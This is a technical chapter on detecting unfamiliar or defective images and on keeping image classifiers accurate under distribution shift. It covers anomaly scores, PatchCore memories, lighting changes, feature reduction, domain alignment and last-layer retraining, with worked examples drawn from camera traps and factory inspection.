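A batch test cannot pick out a single image. If one picture in a batch of 500 shows an unknown species, it changes the distribution of any feature by at most 0.002, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test from the earlier section raises an alarm only at a gap of 0.086. But a project may get only one picture of a new species, and a factory has to identify the individual cracked part to remove it.

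Operators therefore give each image a score for how badly it fits the reference set, and look at the images that score above a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, or anomaly detection in factories, where the training images usually show only faultless parts. The threshold determines how many images operators have to check. If it flags 5% of ordinary images, a network that records 10,000 ordinary images a week produces about 500 false alarms.

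### Four ways to score an image

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence in its own label, the maximum softmax probability. If the final layer gives the classes the scores z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the operator flags an image when the largest of these probabilities is low. This needs no reference set and no extra computation. But the probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so one of them can be high merely because the other classes fit even worse. A striped animal that is missing from the list may get a confident "zebra".

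The Mahalanobis distance ignores the labels and measures how far a representation x lies from the average μ of the reference images, relative to their normal spread:

M(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For the moths in the previous section, whose brightness has a variance of 9 and whose wing spots have a variance of 0.04, the formula reduces to

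M² = (brightness)² / 9 + (spot size)² / 0.04

with both features measured from their averages. A moth at (3, 0), three units brighter than average, has a squared distance of 1. A moth at (0, 1), whose spots are one unit too large, has a squared distance of 25, although it lies closer to the average in ordinary distance. If both features follow bell curves, 61% of ordinary moths have a squared distance above 1, and about four in a million have one above 25. PCA with one component keeps only brightness, so it would place the second moth exactly at the average. The direction that PCA discards carries the whole alarm.

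A single average is a poor reference for a classifier with many classes, because ordinary images may form several separate clusters. The usual solution is to measure the image's distance to the average of each class and use the smallest distance.

Nearest-neighbour distance needs neither classes nor bell curves. It is the average distance from the new image to its k closest reference images:

d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest reference images xᵢ

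With 500 reference moths and k = 1, the moth with large spots is typically about 0.6 from its nearest neighbour, and the bright moth less than 0.1. The score ranks the two correctly even without rescaling the features, because the reference set contains other bright moths but none with such large spots. But with hundreds of features that vary as widely as brightness, even ordinary images lie far from their neighbours, and the difference in spot size is hard to detect.

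*ViM* (2022) combines the classifier's scores with the part of the representation that PCA would throw away. The name stands for virtual-logit matching, a logit being a class score before the softmax. The method works as follows:

1. Keep the leading principal components of the training representations as the main subspace, measured from the point at which all class scores are zero instead of from the average.
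2. For a new image, calculate the residual r, the part of its representation that lies outside this subspace.
3. Turn the length of the residual into the score of an imaginary extra class, z₀ = α‖r‖. The constant α is the average highest class score in training divided by the average length of the residual.
4. Calculate the softmax probability of the extra class:

ViM = exp(z₀) / ( exp(z₀) + Σₖ exp(zₖ) )

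Suppose that the highest class score averages 10 and the residual averages 2, so α is 5. An image with class scores of 10, 4 and 3 and a residual of 2 has a ViM score of 0.50. If the residual is 3 instead, the ViM score is 0.99. The maximum softmax probability is 99.7% in both cases. ViM can therefore respond to some of the changes that, as Badea and colleagues showed, leave a network's outputs untouched. A score of 0.50 is normal here and does not mean that the image has an even chance of being foreign, so the threshold has to come from the scores of ordinary images.

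### Low-variance features in factory inspection

The moth example is artificial, but Rippel, Mertens and Merhof found the same pattern in photographs of manufactured parts (*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, 2020). They used MVTec AD, a collection of 15 kinds of objects and materials whose training images show no defects. They passed the images through EfficientNet-B4, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and scored them by Mahalanobis distance. They then repeated the test with only some of the principal components. The table gives the best layer's AUROC, here the probability that a defective part scores higher than a good one.

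| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7% |
| Those with the most variance, up to 99% of the total | 93.4% |
| Those with the most variance, up to 95% of the total | 87.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 1% of the total | 96.1% |
| Those with the least variance, 0.01% of the total | 89.6% |

The last row uses about 16 components on average, which together account for only 0.01% of the variance, yet they perform better than the components that account for 95% of it. Good parts hardly differ from one another along these components, so a defect stands out. Rippel and colleagues add that a network trained only on good parts would struggle to learn such features because they hardly vary among those parts, whereas a network pretrained on varied photographs already has them.

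Correlations between features also matter. When the researchers divided each feature by its own spread but ignored the correlations, AUROC at the same layer was only 85.1%. In a defective part, two features that normally rise and fall together may each have an ordinary value while the difference between them is unusual.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) examined a network trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the low-variance components of its final features contributed little to telling the ten classes apart, but that unfamiliar images varied more along them than familiar ones did. Reducing the number of features to suit the classifier may therefore remove information needed to flag unfamiliar images.

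In *PaDiM*, Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020) compared PCA with an even simpler way to reduce the number of features, which is to pick some at random. Their method fits a separate bell curve to the features at each position in the image and scores each patch by its Mahalanobis distance from the curve for that position. The highest patch score becomes the score of the image. With all 448 features per patch, the method located defective pixels with an AUROC of 97.1%. With only 100 features, the AUROC was 96.7% for random selection and 93.5% for PCA. Ten random selections gave almost identical averages, so the result did not depend on which features were picked. Like Rippel and colleagues, Defard and colleagues suggest that the directions with the highest variance may not be the ones that separate good parts from bad.

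#### The price of small variances

A small variance is easy to misjudge, and the Mahalanobis distance divides by it. If the estimated variance of the wing spots came out at 0.01 instead of 0.04, every spot's contribution to the squared distance would be four times too large. With fewer images than features, the covariance matrix cannot even be inverted. Rippel and colleagues solve this by shrinkage, which mixes in a multiple of the identity matrix:

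Σ′ = (1 − ρ) Σ + ρ × (average variance) × I

This protects against division by tiny numbers but makes the alarm less sensitive. For the moths, a mixing weight ρ of just 1% raises the variance of the spots from 0.04 to 0.085, which lowers the squared distance of the large-spotted moth from 25 to about 12.

In theory, if the features follow bell curves, the squared distances follow the chi-square distribution, which can be used to set the threshold. For the two moth features, a threshold of 5.99 would flag 5% of ordinary moths. Rippel and colleagues tested such thresholds on real parts. They aimed to flag 0.3% of good parts, but with the smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, they flagged 13.5%. Keeping only the high-variance components reduced this to 5.8%, while keeping only the low-variance ones raised it to 18.9%. With the larger EfficientNet-B4 and all its features, they flagged 44.7%. These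 good parts were photographed under the same conditions as the training images, so the theoretical threshold failed even when the inputs had not changed. Operators should instead set the threshold from the scores of ordinary images kept out of the fitting.

### PatchCore and its memory

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021) introduced PatchCore, which applies the nearest-neighbour distance to small patches. A crack may occupy one patch in several hundred and barely change the average features of the whole image. PatchCore therefore stores the features of every patch from the good training images and compares each new patch with all of them, regardless of position.

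*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version with 784 patches per image. The score of a patch is its average distance to the nine nearest patches in the memory, and the score of an image is the highest of its patch scores:

score(image) = max over patches p of (1/9) × Σ ‖p − mᵢ‖

With 200 to 300 training images, the memory would hold some 200,000 patches, too many to search quickly. PatchCore thins it in three steps:

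1. Keep one patch.
2. Find the patch that lies furthest from its nearest kept patch, and keep it too.
3. Repeat step 2 until the memory has the planned size.

Suppose six patches have a single feature with values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 5 and 9, and the memory has room for three. Starting from 0, the procedure keeps 9 and then 5, so every discarded patch lies within 0.3 of a kept one. A random choice would often lose the patch at 5, and the system would then raise a false alarm whenever that rare but normal pattern appeared. A version that keeps 1% of the patches shrinks the memory a hundredfold. But the procedure tends to keep outliers of every kind, so if a defective part slips into the training images, its patches are very likely to stay in the memory.

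### Performance under changed lighting

MVTec AD consists of controlled photographs of neatly aligned parts. PatchCore reaches an image-level AUROC of 99.1% on it, which leaves little room for improvement. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the photographs' backgrounds with random textures and left the parts unchanged. The performance of popular methods fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and their ranking sometimes changed.

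*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor with more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent vials, overlapping walnuts and shiny cans. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, provides one hidden test set in the regular lighting and another of the same scenes under varied lighting. Because both sets show the same parts and defects, the difference between the two scores is due to the lighting.

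The table shows the average F1 for marking defective pixels. EfficientAD and MSFlow are older methods that train a network on good parts. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) both use a patch memory like PatchCore's, but with features from the foundation models DINOv2 and DINOv3.

| Method | Regular lighting | Varied lighting |
|---|---|---|
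| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% |

PatchCore did badly even in regular lighting, so lighting cannot be its main problem on these products. When the light varied, MSFlow lost more than half of its score and SuperADD lost three points. Roming and colleagues had also multiplied the pixel values of their training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, so the memory already contained darker and brighter versions of each part. Better features alone do not explain the gap between the memory methods, because the methods also differ in image size, clean-up of the defect maps and thresholds. Zhang and colleagues chose their thresholds using test images with known defects, which a factory starting a new product would not have. Roming and colleagues held back an eighth of the defect-free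 training images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their patch distances, multiplied by a constant factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

Even SuperADD is unreliable. Its F1 score on cans was 11.6% in regular lighting and 0.4% in varied lighting, and it often failed to detect thin scratches and missing parts.

*Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results by type of lighting for another method, which rebuilds each image from its normal patterns and flags whatever it cannot rebuild. Underexposed images lowered image-level AUROC by 2.6 and 4.0 points in two versions of the model, while overexposed images raised it by about one point. These losses may understate the effect on a system with a fixed threshold, because they only reflect how well the model ranks defective parts above good parts in the same light. If dim light raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but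 such a system might flag every part on the line.

### When a harmless change raises every score

Suppose a technician refocuses the lens and every wing spot now appears 0.4 larger, which is two standard deviations. With the threshold of 5.99, the share of ordinary moths that the system flags rises from 5% to 42%. If every moth had become 0.4 brighter instead, the share would have stayed at about 5%. Dividing by a small variance makes a score better at finding small defects, but also more easily upset by small changes in the camera. *NFAD* (2026) names changes in lighting, background and viewpoint as causes of such false alarms in factories.

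When all the scores from one camera rise together, the operator is again dealing with a change across a whole batch of images. A two-sample test on the scores can confirm the rise, and looking at a few dozen of the images will usually show whether the lens is dirty or only the season has changed. Even if the change is harmless, the system needs a new baseline for what counts as ordinary.

#### Normalising by site

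The simplest correction is to subtract each site's typical score, or to set a separate threshold for each site. This brings the number of alarms back to normal, but it cannot correct how images from the same site rank against each other. For example, a moth whose spots are one unit too small had a squared distance of 25 before the refocusing. Afterwards its spots appear only 0.6 units too small and its squared distance is 9. About a fifth of ordinary moths now score higher than that, so any threshold at that site that flags this moth will flag them too.

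Subtracting the site's average features before calculating the distance solves the problem if the change moves every image equally. A few images are enough to estimate the average of one feature. With 25 ordinary moths, the average spot size has a standard error of 0.04. The estimate is misleading, however, if the sample includes many moths that are not ordinary. If half the moths at a new site belong to an unknown species with spots one unit larger, the site average falls midway between the two species. Typical moths of both species then have a squared distance of 6.25, so the score no longer separates them. Recentring also removes the effect of a permanent fault from the score, so an operator who recentres automatically will not be alerted to a slowly fogging lens.

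Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, use up to eight images from the new production lot that a person has confirmed to be free of defects. At each position in the image, they calculate the average features μ of these images and the directions V in which the images differ from one another. They then remove those directions from each new image's features f:

f′ = f − V Vᵀ (f − μ)

Eight images give at most seven such directions per position. For PatchCore and similar methods, the correction removes the same directions from the stored training features and rebuilds the memory. On MVTec AD 2, this raised PatchCore's image-level AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6%. The gain was only 2.2 points on another dataset with changed backgrounds, light and viewpoints, and results were mixed across detectors on two datasets without deliberate shifts. Other corrections given the same confirmed images did not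 do as well, so the gain does not come only from having images of the new lot.

SPARC removes what varies among the confirmed images and keeps the rest, which is roughly the reverse of reducing dimensions with PCA. It does not remove changes that all the confirmed images share, so it would not correct for the refocused lens. It can also erase a defect that lies in one of the removed directions. It assumes that each part appears in the same place in every image, which is true on many production lines but not for camera traps.

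*NFAD* does not need images from the new conditions. It alters training images without changing their content, records how their features shift, and suppresses shifts in those directions when it scores new images. This type of method can only account for the kinds of change that its designers thought to imitate.

#### Updating the memory

A system with a patch memory can also learn from its false alarms. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, an inspector corrects the memory without changing the network. Corrections helped most for products whose memory had covered the normal patterns poorly. Because the score is an average over nine neighbours, adding one matching patch lowers it by only about a ninth, so clearing a recurring false alarm may take several examples.

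A person should confirm each apparent false alarm before the system adds it to the patch memory, because some may be real defects. *CANDI* (2026) illustrates the risk, though for time series instead of images. It selects probable false alarms and adapts the detector to them. In two of its datasets, about 10% and 25% of the selected samples were real anomalies. Such an error would be hard to undo in a patch memory. Once the memory holds enough patches from one type of crack, parts with the same crack get low scores and no longer come up for inspection. Later thinning will tend to keep the cracked patches because they are unlike the rest. The operator should therefore keep the original memory so that a bad update can be reversed.

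## Whether reduced features still separate the classes after a shift

Some monitoring systems also run the classifier on reduced features. Features that are useful for detecting a shift may still be poor for classification, because a classifier needs features that separate the classes both before and after the images change.

### Variance, separation and stability

A feature has high variance if its values differ widely between images. It separates the classes if its class averages are far apart compared with the spread within each class. It is stable if its values for images of the same class stay in the same range at another site or with another camera. A feature can have any one of these properties without the other two.

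Two equally common species of moth might have the same average brightness but differ by 0.8 in the average size of their wing spots. Within each species, brightness has a variance of 9 and spot size a variance of 0.04, as in the earlier examples. PCA keeps brightness because it varies more, but a classifier based on brightness alone is wrong half the time. A classifier based on spot size, with its threshold halfway between the two averages, is wrong on only 2.3% of the moths. If refocusing the lens then makes every spot appear 0.4 larger, as in the previous section, the average moth of the small-spotted species lies exactly on the threshold. The classifier mislabels half of that species, and its overall error rises to 25%.

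Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labelled images to find directions that separate the classes. It looks for the direction w with the largest ratio

J(w) = (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

where S_b records how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and S_w how far the images lie from the average of their own class. With two classes, the best direction is S_w⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B). For the moths, this gives brightness a weight of 0/9 = 0 and spot size a weight of 0.8/0.04 = 20. With C classes there are at most C − 1 such directions, so the 33 classes of DeepFaune-SSA would allow at most 32 reduced features.

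LDA accounts for a feature's stability under a change only if the labelled images include that change. If half of the moth photographs came from before the refocusing and half from after it, the variance of spot size within each species would double to 0.08, and LDA would give spot size half the weight. Training on images from many sites therefore leads LDA to favour features that are stable across those sites, but it does not protect against a change that none of the images contain.

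| Method | High variance | Class separation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Yes | No | No |
| LDA | No | Yes | Only for changes present in the labelled images |
| Random projection | No | No | No |
| Matryoshka representations | No | Yes, when trained with labels | Only for changes present in the training images |

The table shows which properties each method selects for, but a feature may have the others by chance, and with PCA it often does. In CLIP, a foundation model that matches pictures with texts, the components with the most variance mainly separate broad categories. *LiteEmbed* (2026) compared 75 classes of dogs, cats, vehicles, food and buildings. Along the first component, classes from different categories were on average five times as far apart as classes from the same category. For the next four components, the ratio was only 1.6. A project could therefore rely on the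 first component to tell a cat from a building, but not to tell two breeds of dog apart.

*Subdomain-aware representation compression for pretrained image embeddings* (2026) also found that PCA often helps an algorithm group images of the same class together, in several cases with a quarter of the features or fewer. The study computed the components from 5,000 images in each collection and tested the grouping on the rest of that collection, so the result does not show whether PCA would still help with images from a different site.

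### When extra features protect a classifier

Suppose a feature is normally distributed within each class, with a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 for class A and −1 for class B. If the classes are equally common, a classifier with its threshold at zero misclassifies 15.9% of the images. If the camera then adds 0.5 to the feature in every image, the error rate rises to 18.8%.

If the classifier adds up four independent features of this kind, the class averages of the sum are +4 and −4 and its standard deviation is 2, so the error is 2.3%. The same shift of 0.5 in one of the features moves the sum by a quarter of a standard deviation and raises the error to 2.6%. Reducing the four features to one would give a higher error before the shift and a larger loss of accuracy after it.

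A larger shift can reverse this advantage:

| Shift in one feature | Error with only that feature | Error with all four | Error with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 42.1% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 15.4% | 4.2% |

Dropping the unstable feature lowers accuracy by about two points when the inputs have not shifted, but raises it once the shift exceeds about 1.2. The classifier with all the features is always more accurate on the original test set, so an operator who chooses features by that accuracy will keep the unstable one.

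The protection also depends on the features shifting separately. If all four shift by 0.5 in the same direction, the error rises to 8.0%, the same as when a single feature shifts by 2. A film on the lens could easily have this effect, because it changes many features at once.

*Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) gives an example in which keeping more features made a classifier much less accurate on noisy images. With 32 principal components, it was right on 95.8% of clean test images and 94.5% of images with added random noise. With 64 components, its accuracy was almost the same on clean images (95.7%) but fell to 10.1% on noisy ones, a failure that testing on clean images alone would have missed. The extra components have the least variance, so noise that is small relative to the normal spread of the leading components can be very large relative to theirs. The same sensitivity made low-variance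 components good at revealing defects in factory parts.

### Discriminant analysis on pretrained features

In *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited*, Kumar, Karhana and colleagues (2026) tested whether LDA improves a classifier built on a pretrained network whose weights are left unchanged. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on features from six such networks, using either all the features or a set reduced by LDA, PCA or one of seven other methods. Two of the three datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, contain many kinds of objects and have 500 training images per class. The third contains 200 bird species with about 30 training images each. Most of the reductions, including LDA and PCA, kept 99 or 199 features, one fewer than the number of classes. The table shows the accuracy for four of the networks.

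| Network | CIFAR-100, all features | PCA | LDA | Birds, all features | PCA | LDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.9% | 65.1% | 67.0% | 62.9% | 55.4% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.8% | 76.7% | 78.8% | 75.7% | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| DINOv2 (small) | 80.7% | 80.6% | 82.4% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Across six networks and two object datasets, LDA beat the full features in 11 of 12 combinations, by up to 4.5 points. On the bird dataset, LDA did worse than the full features with all six networks, by 2.1 to 7.1 points, and none of the other reductions beat the full features either. Kumar and colleagues conclude that LDA suits broad categories but loses the subtle details that distinguish similar species.

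The number of training images is another possible explanation, and their results support it. When they cut CIFAR-100 to 50 training images per class, LDA lost there too, by 3.0 points with ResNet-18 and 3.9 with ResNet-50, although the categories were as broad as before. The birds had even fewer images per class. Separating the two explanations would require a test with 500 images of each bird species, or 30 of each object. Wildlife projects often have both similar species and few pictures of the rare ones, so keeping the full features is advisable under either explanation.

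LDA's gains on the object datasets may also be smaller than they look. Kumar and colleagues used a single setting of the penalty that keeps logistic regression from fitting its training images too closely. With ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, even PCA, which ignores the labels, raised accuracy from 59.8% to 64.5%. This suggests that the classifier fitted the full features too closely, and a stronger penalty might have achieved much of the same gain without reducing the features.

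The study did not test a shift. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the results show how well LDA separates the classes, but not whether it would still separate them at a new site.

### What random projection guarantees

Random projection takes no account of labels or variance, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that any n points can be mapped to a shorter list of features in such a way that the distances between all of them stay nearly the same. A common version of the result allows every squared distance to change by at most a fraction ε, and shows that this is possible with

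k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

features. The number does not depend on how many features the images had originally. For 10,000 images and a distortion of 20%, k is about 2,126. This is more than ResNet-50 produces (2,048), and several times what ViT-B/16 (768) or the small DINOv2 (384) produce. The guarantee therefore gives no reason to shorten these representations, let alone to keep only 32 features. Even if ε is allowed to approach 100%, the formula asks for 221 features.

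The formula gives a worst-case limit for all pairs of images at once, and the distance between a typical pair is distorted less. With 32 features and normally distributed random weights, the squared distance between two images is typically off by about 25%. However, classes can become hard to tell apart even when distances are approximately preserved. Suppose that a representation has 512 independent features with a variance of 1 within each class, and that the averages of two classes lie four standard deviations apart. A good linear classifier then has an error of 2.3%. The average squared distance is 1,024 between two images of the same class and 1,040 between images of different classes. This difference of 1.6% is far smaller than a distortion of 20%, so the classes could lose most of their separation while all distances stayed within the guarantee. A random projection to 32 features keeps,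 on average, only a sixteenth of the squared distance between the class averages, relative to the spread. The averages then lie about one standard deviation apart, and the error rises to about 31%.

Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the loss may be smaller or larger. An operator can measure the loss on labelled images before adopting a projection.

### Representations trained to be cut short

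A network can also learn to put the most useful information at the beginning of its list of features. Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, named this approach after the Russian dolls that fit inside one another. They trained a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features to classify ImageNet photographs from the first 8 features, from the first 16, and so on, doubling each time up to all 2,048. Each length m has its own linear classifier W⁽ᵐ⁾, and training minimises the sum of all their losses:

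loss = Σₘ cₘ × L( W⁽ᵐ⁾ z₁:ₘ , y )

Here z₁:ₘ is the list cut after m features, L is the usual classification loss, and cₘ is the weight given to length m, set to 1 for every length. Since the first eight features count towards all nine losses, training pushes them to separate the classes as well as eight numbers can. An operator can later shorten the list without retraining the network.

Kusupati and colleagues also tested the network on images unlike those in its training set. ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of similar photographs, ImageNet-R consists of paintings, toys and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch of drawings. The table shows accuracy by the number of features kept.

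| Features kept | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5% | 55.6% | 23.6% | 18.0% |
| 32 | 75.3% | 63.1% | 31.5% | 22.5% |
| 128 | 76.5% | 64.7% | 34.5% | 23.7% |
| 2,048 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 35.1% | 23.7% |

Cutting the list from 2,048 features to 32 removed only about 2% of the accuracy on ImageNet and 3% on ImageNet-V2, but 5% on the drawings and 10% on the renditions (ImageNet-R). A test on ImageNet alone would therefore understate the loss on images that look very different. The nesting doesn't seem to be the cause, because separate networks trained with just 32 features did slightly worse on all four sets. With all 2,048 features, however, the nested network was less accurate on ImageNet-R than an ordinary network, which reached 37.1%. The claim by Kusupati and colleagues that their representations are at least as robust as the originals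 does not hold there.

Shortening the feature list reduced accuracy most on rare classes that the network had not seen in training. In a test on a stream of new and familiar classes, cutting the list to 64 features lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.5% on frequent familiar classes and from 12.9% to 6.2% on rare new ones. Familiar classes need few features because the network has learned to put the differences between them first. Even with one labelled example per class, 32 features did as well as 2,048 on ImageNet-V2, which has the same thousand classes as ImageNet. A new species may differ from known ones in a detail stored late in the list, so a project that expects new species should keep the whole list.

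Later work, mostly on text, questions how much Matryoshka training contributes. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* cites a 2026 study by Takeshita and colleagues as finding that ordinary representations also tolerate truncation, and that Matryoshka training matters only when the truncation is severe. *MIC* (2026) reports that even with this training, quality often drops sharply at short lengths, and that the Matryoshka loss does not control how the features vary together.

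Other researchers use sparse lists, in which most entries are zero and only the few non-zero ones need storing. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) revisits sparse coding as an alternative to shortening a dense list. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines the two ideas by training nested autoencoders of increasing size, each of which has to rebuild the input from only the first part of the list. This training rewards reconstruction instead of correct labels, so, as with PCA, the result depends more on what takes up much of the input than on what distinguishes the classes.

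### Aligning two sites

Some reduction methods are designed to find features that have the same distribution in the training images and in images from the new site. They require labelled training images and unlabelled images from the new site.

- Transfer component analysis chooses a projection that makes the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets small while keeping much of the variance.
- Subspace alignment runs PCA separately on each set, which gives two lists of directions, P for training and Q for the new site. It multiplies the reduced training features by PᵀQ to bring them into line with those from the new site, and trains the classifier on the result.
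- CORAL, short for correlation alignment, changes the training features so that they vary together in the same way as those at the new site. It multiplies them by C_new^(1/2) C_train^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of each set. It does not shorten the list.

The simplest form of alignment is to subtract each site's average features, as in the previous section. For the refocused lens, this brings the error back to 2.3%. But suppose the lens stays the same and the large-spotted species goes from half of the moths to 90%. The average spot size rises by 0.32, although no moth looks different. Subtracting this rise pushes many large-spotted moths below the threshold, and the error increases from 2.3% to 31%.

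A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues is the usual justification for alignment. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Leaving out a term for the limited number of images, it says

error at the new site ≤ error in training + ½ d + λ

where d measures how easily classifiers can tell the two sets of images apart, and λ is the smallest total error that any single classifier of the chosen type could make on both. Alignment reduces d, and training on labelled images reduces the training error. Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new site, and many methods treat it as small and constant.

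Zhao and colleagues show with an example that alignment can make λ large. In training, a feature runs from −1 to 0, and images above −0.5 belong to class B. At the new site it runs from 1 to 2, and images below 1.5 belong to class B. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as B makes no mistakes at either site. Adding 1 to the training values and subtracting 1 from the new ones aligns the two sets perfectly, so that both run from 0 to 1. But the upper half is now class B in training and class A at the new site. Any classifier's error rates at the two sites therefore add up to 100%, and λ has gone from 0 to 1. Alignment can do this even when the classes are equally common at both sites, as they are here.

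When the frequencies differ, perfect alignment always causes errors. For two classes, Zhao and colleagues prove that

error in training + error at the new site ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

where d_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the class frequencies of the two sites and d_Z is the same distance between their representations, provided that d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. If the mix changes from 90:10 to 50:50, as in the first section, and the alignment is perfect, the two errors add up to at least 7.3%. The actual minimum is much higher. Identical representations make the classifier assign label B equally often at both sites, but B makes up 10% of the images at one and 50% at the other. Whatever share it chooses, the two errors add up to at least 40%.

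Zhao and colleagues tested this with DANN, a method that trains a network to align features across datasets until a second network can no longer predict which dataset an image came from. They used three collections of digits with different class frequencies. In four experiments, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly within the first ten rounds of training and then slowly declined as the alignment continued, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. An operator without labels from the new site cannot see when the decline begins.

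*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proposes matching the features class by class, so that the alignment doesn't try to remove differences caused only by a change in class frequencies. Without labels from the new site, this requires estimating the new class frequencies, and errors in that estimate cause errors in the alignment.

Alignment also makes monitoring harder, because features with the same distribution at every site cannot reveal changes in the class mix, which are often what the project is meant to measure. For the same reason, a two-sample test on aligned features would find no shift, however much the images had changed. Shift tests therefore need to use the features from before alignment.

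### Good features with the wrong weights

A classifier can fail at a new site even though its representation still separates the classes, because its final layer relies on the wrong features. Suppose one feature describes the animal, with class averages of +1 and −1, and another describes the scenery, with averages of +2 and −2 because the two species live in different habitats. Both have a variance of 1 within each class. At the original site, the best final layer gives the scenery feature twice the weight of the animal feature and has an error of 1.3%. Its error rises to 33% at a new site where the scenery is unrelated to the species, and to 91% where the habitats are reversed. A final layer that used only the animal feature would have an error of 15.9% at every site.

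*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied such a case with real networks. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background. For a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, it rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. For a network trained only on matching backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned features of the birds, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background.

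The remedy is simple:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the labelled images.
2. Discard the final layer and leave the rest of the network unchanged.
3. Collect a small labelled set in which every combination of class and background is equally common.
4. Train a new final layer on this set, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

In the main experiment, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background had helped classification when it matched the bird. The procedure can be seen as a reduction that selects features that both separate the classes and remain stable. It finds the stable features because the balanced set contains images in which the unstable ones point to the wrong class.

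Retraining the final layer cannot recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images with a digit in the top half and another picture below it, where the digit was an easy but misleading clue to the class. When the digit matched the class in 99% of the training images, a new final layer could still classify the lower picture from the features with high accuracy. This no longer worked when the digit always matched and the lower picture was a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit. Retraining also did little for ImageNet-R when the balanced images varied only in their backgrounds, because ImageNet-R mainly changes how the objects themselves look.

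In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical images and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading clues. The strong result on Waterbirds may partly reflect how cleanly that dataset separates the bird from the background. In camera-trap pictures, a single feature may respond to both the animal and the vegetation around it, and changing that feature's weight cannot separate the two.

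If a project reduces its stored representations with PCA and discards the originals, it may lose the feature that separates two species at a new site, and a new final layer can't use a feature that is missing from its input. Saving storage is rarely a good reason to take this risk, since the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 take up only about 31 megabytes for 10,000 images. A project can keep all the features for classification and make a reduced copy for its shift tests.

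### Why two-dimensional maps mislead

Researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP to reduce a representation to a two-dimensional map, in which images of the same class tend to form clusters. Such a map can help people browse a collection, but it does not reliably show how new images relate to the old ones.

t-SNE first calculates how likely each image i would be to choose image j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), summed over all images k other than i

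It then moves the points on the map until the neighbours there match these probabilities as closely as possible. The method sets the width σᵢ separately for each image, so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours. If a picture of an unknown species lies ten times as far from every other image as an ordinary picture does, its width becomes ten times as large and its probabilities stay the same. The map may then place it at the edge of a known class's cluster, although its nearest-neighbour distance would have raised an alarm. UMAP has the same weakness, because it measures distances relative to the nearest neighbour and gives that neighbour full weight, however far away it is. For similar reasons, cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters are poor measures of how varied the classes are and how much they differ from each other.

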